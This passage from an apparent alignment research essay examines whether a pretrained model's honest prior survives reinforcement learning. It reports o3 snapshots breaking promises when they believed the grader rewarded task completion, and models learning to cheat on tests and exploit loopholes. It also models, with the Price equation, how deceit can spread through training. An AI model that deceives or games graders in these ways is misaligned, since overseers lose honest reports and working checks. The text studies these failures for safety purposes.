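|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier snapshot and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. The late snapshot had broken the promise about as often before it was given any documents, so the documents had not taught it to be dishonest. It nearly always kept the promise when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so it was not committed to dishonesty, but it lacked the ability to keep to the norm when breaking it would bring a reward.

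#### Is a child's wish for approval any different?

Byrnes thinks a child who behaves well to please its parents differs from a robot rewarded for following rules in what triggers the reward. In people, approval reward responds to their own thoughts, including the thought of how a friend would react, so they can come to value honesty even in private. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever they noticed a robot following the rules, Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules.

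Outside rewards can distort children's motives too. In Warneken and Tomasello's experiment, material rewards weakened toddlers' willingness to help, but nobody had designed that willingness.

The o3 snapshots show what reinforcement learning can do without the safety training that finished models receive, but the problem also appears in other models. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during the training of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also found that teaching gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the grader's average influence on its behaviour in other tasks from 33 to 86 percentage points. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without being told to.

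#### Whether a good prior can survive

One reply is that rewards for competence need not make a model less kind. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to predict how traits change in training. In its simplest form,

ΔT = Cov(w, t) / w̄

Here t is the trait, T is its average level, w is success and w̄ is average success. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the trait tends to accompany success. Suppose a model deceives its user in 20 per cent of attempts at a task, and deceitful attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and honest ones 40 per cent. If training strengthened attempts in proportion to their success, one round would raise the rate of deceit to 27 per cent. With the success rates reversed, it would fall to 14 per cent. Deceit is not directly rewarded or penalised in either case. In the paper's simulations,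 traits that accompanied rewarded qualities also became more common, and traits that accompanied the absence of those qualities became less common.

Developers could therefore protect a prosocial prior by making sure cheating fails. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, scores on most of the conversation tests improved during reinforcement learning, which gives some reason for hope. However, closing every loophole gets harder as tasks get longer and graders have more to check.

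Another reply is that the prior still contributes more than later training does. Byrnes gives a partly invented example in which an untrained network would produce a certain difficult proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained model with a probability of 0.1 per cent, and a fully trained one with a probability of 30 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement. This is less reassuring for values than for mathematics, because honesty and deceit are both common in text. A pretrained model can already do either, so a small amount of further training can determine which it does.

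The starting point can also affect which behaviour reinforcement learning finds. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model tries common behaviours more often, so they have more chances to earn reward and can crowd out rare ones. A model that starts out honest might therefore settle on honest ways to succeed before it discovers a dishonest one. *Physics of RL* uses another simplified model, in which a lower initial probability of reward-seeking only delays its takeover. Sufficiently varied training overcomes the delay, because seeking reward works in every environment. Each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplies the variety of training needed by a roughly constant factor. Neither simplified model shows how much protection a real prior provides.

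A child's social drives keep operating after each lesson, but pretraining ends before reinforcement learning starts. Of the four differences, this one most weakens the claim that a prior's influence lasts. Byrnes holds that people unlearn a desire if their drives stop rewarding it. If a ten-year-old grows careless about a friend's feelings, the friend's distress or anger can still hurt and teach the lesson again. Nothing in the model renews the influence of pretraining in this way. If the new rewards favour deceit, a tendency towards honesty can slow the change, but only developers can supply lasting pressure against it. A prior can therefore stand in for a predisposition only at the start of value learning.
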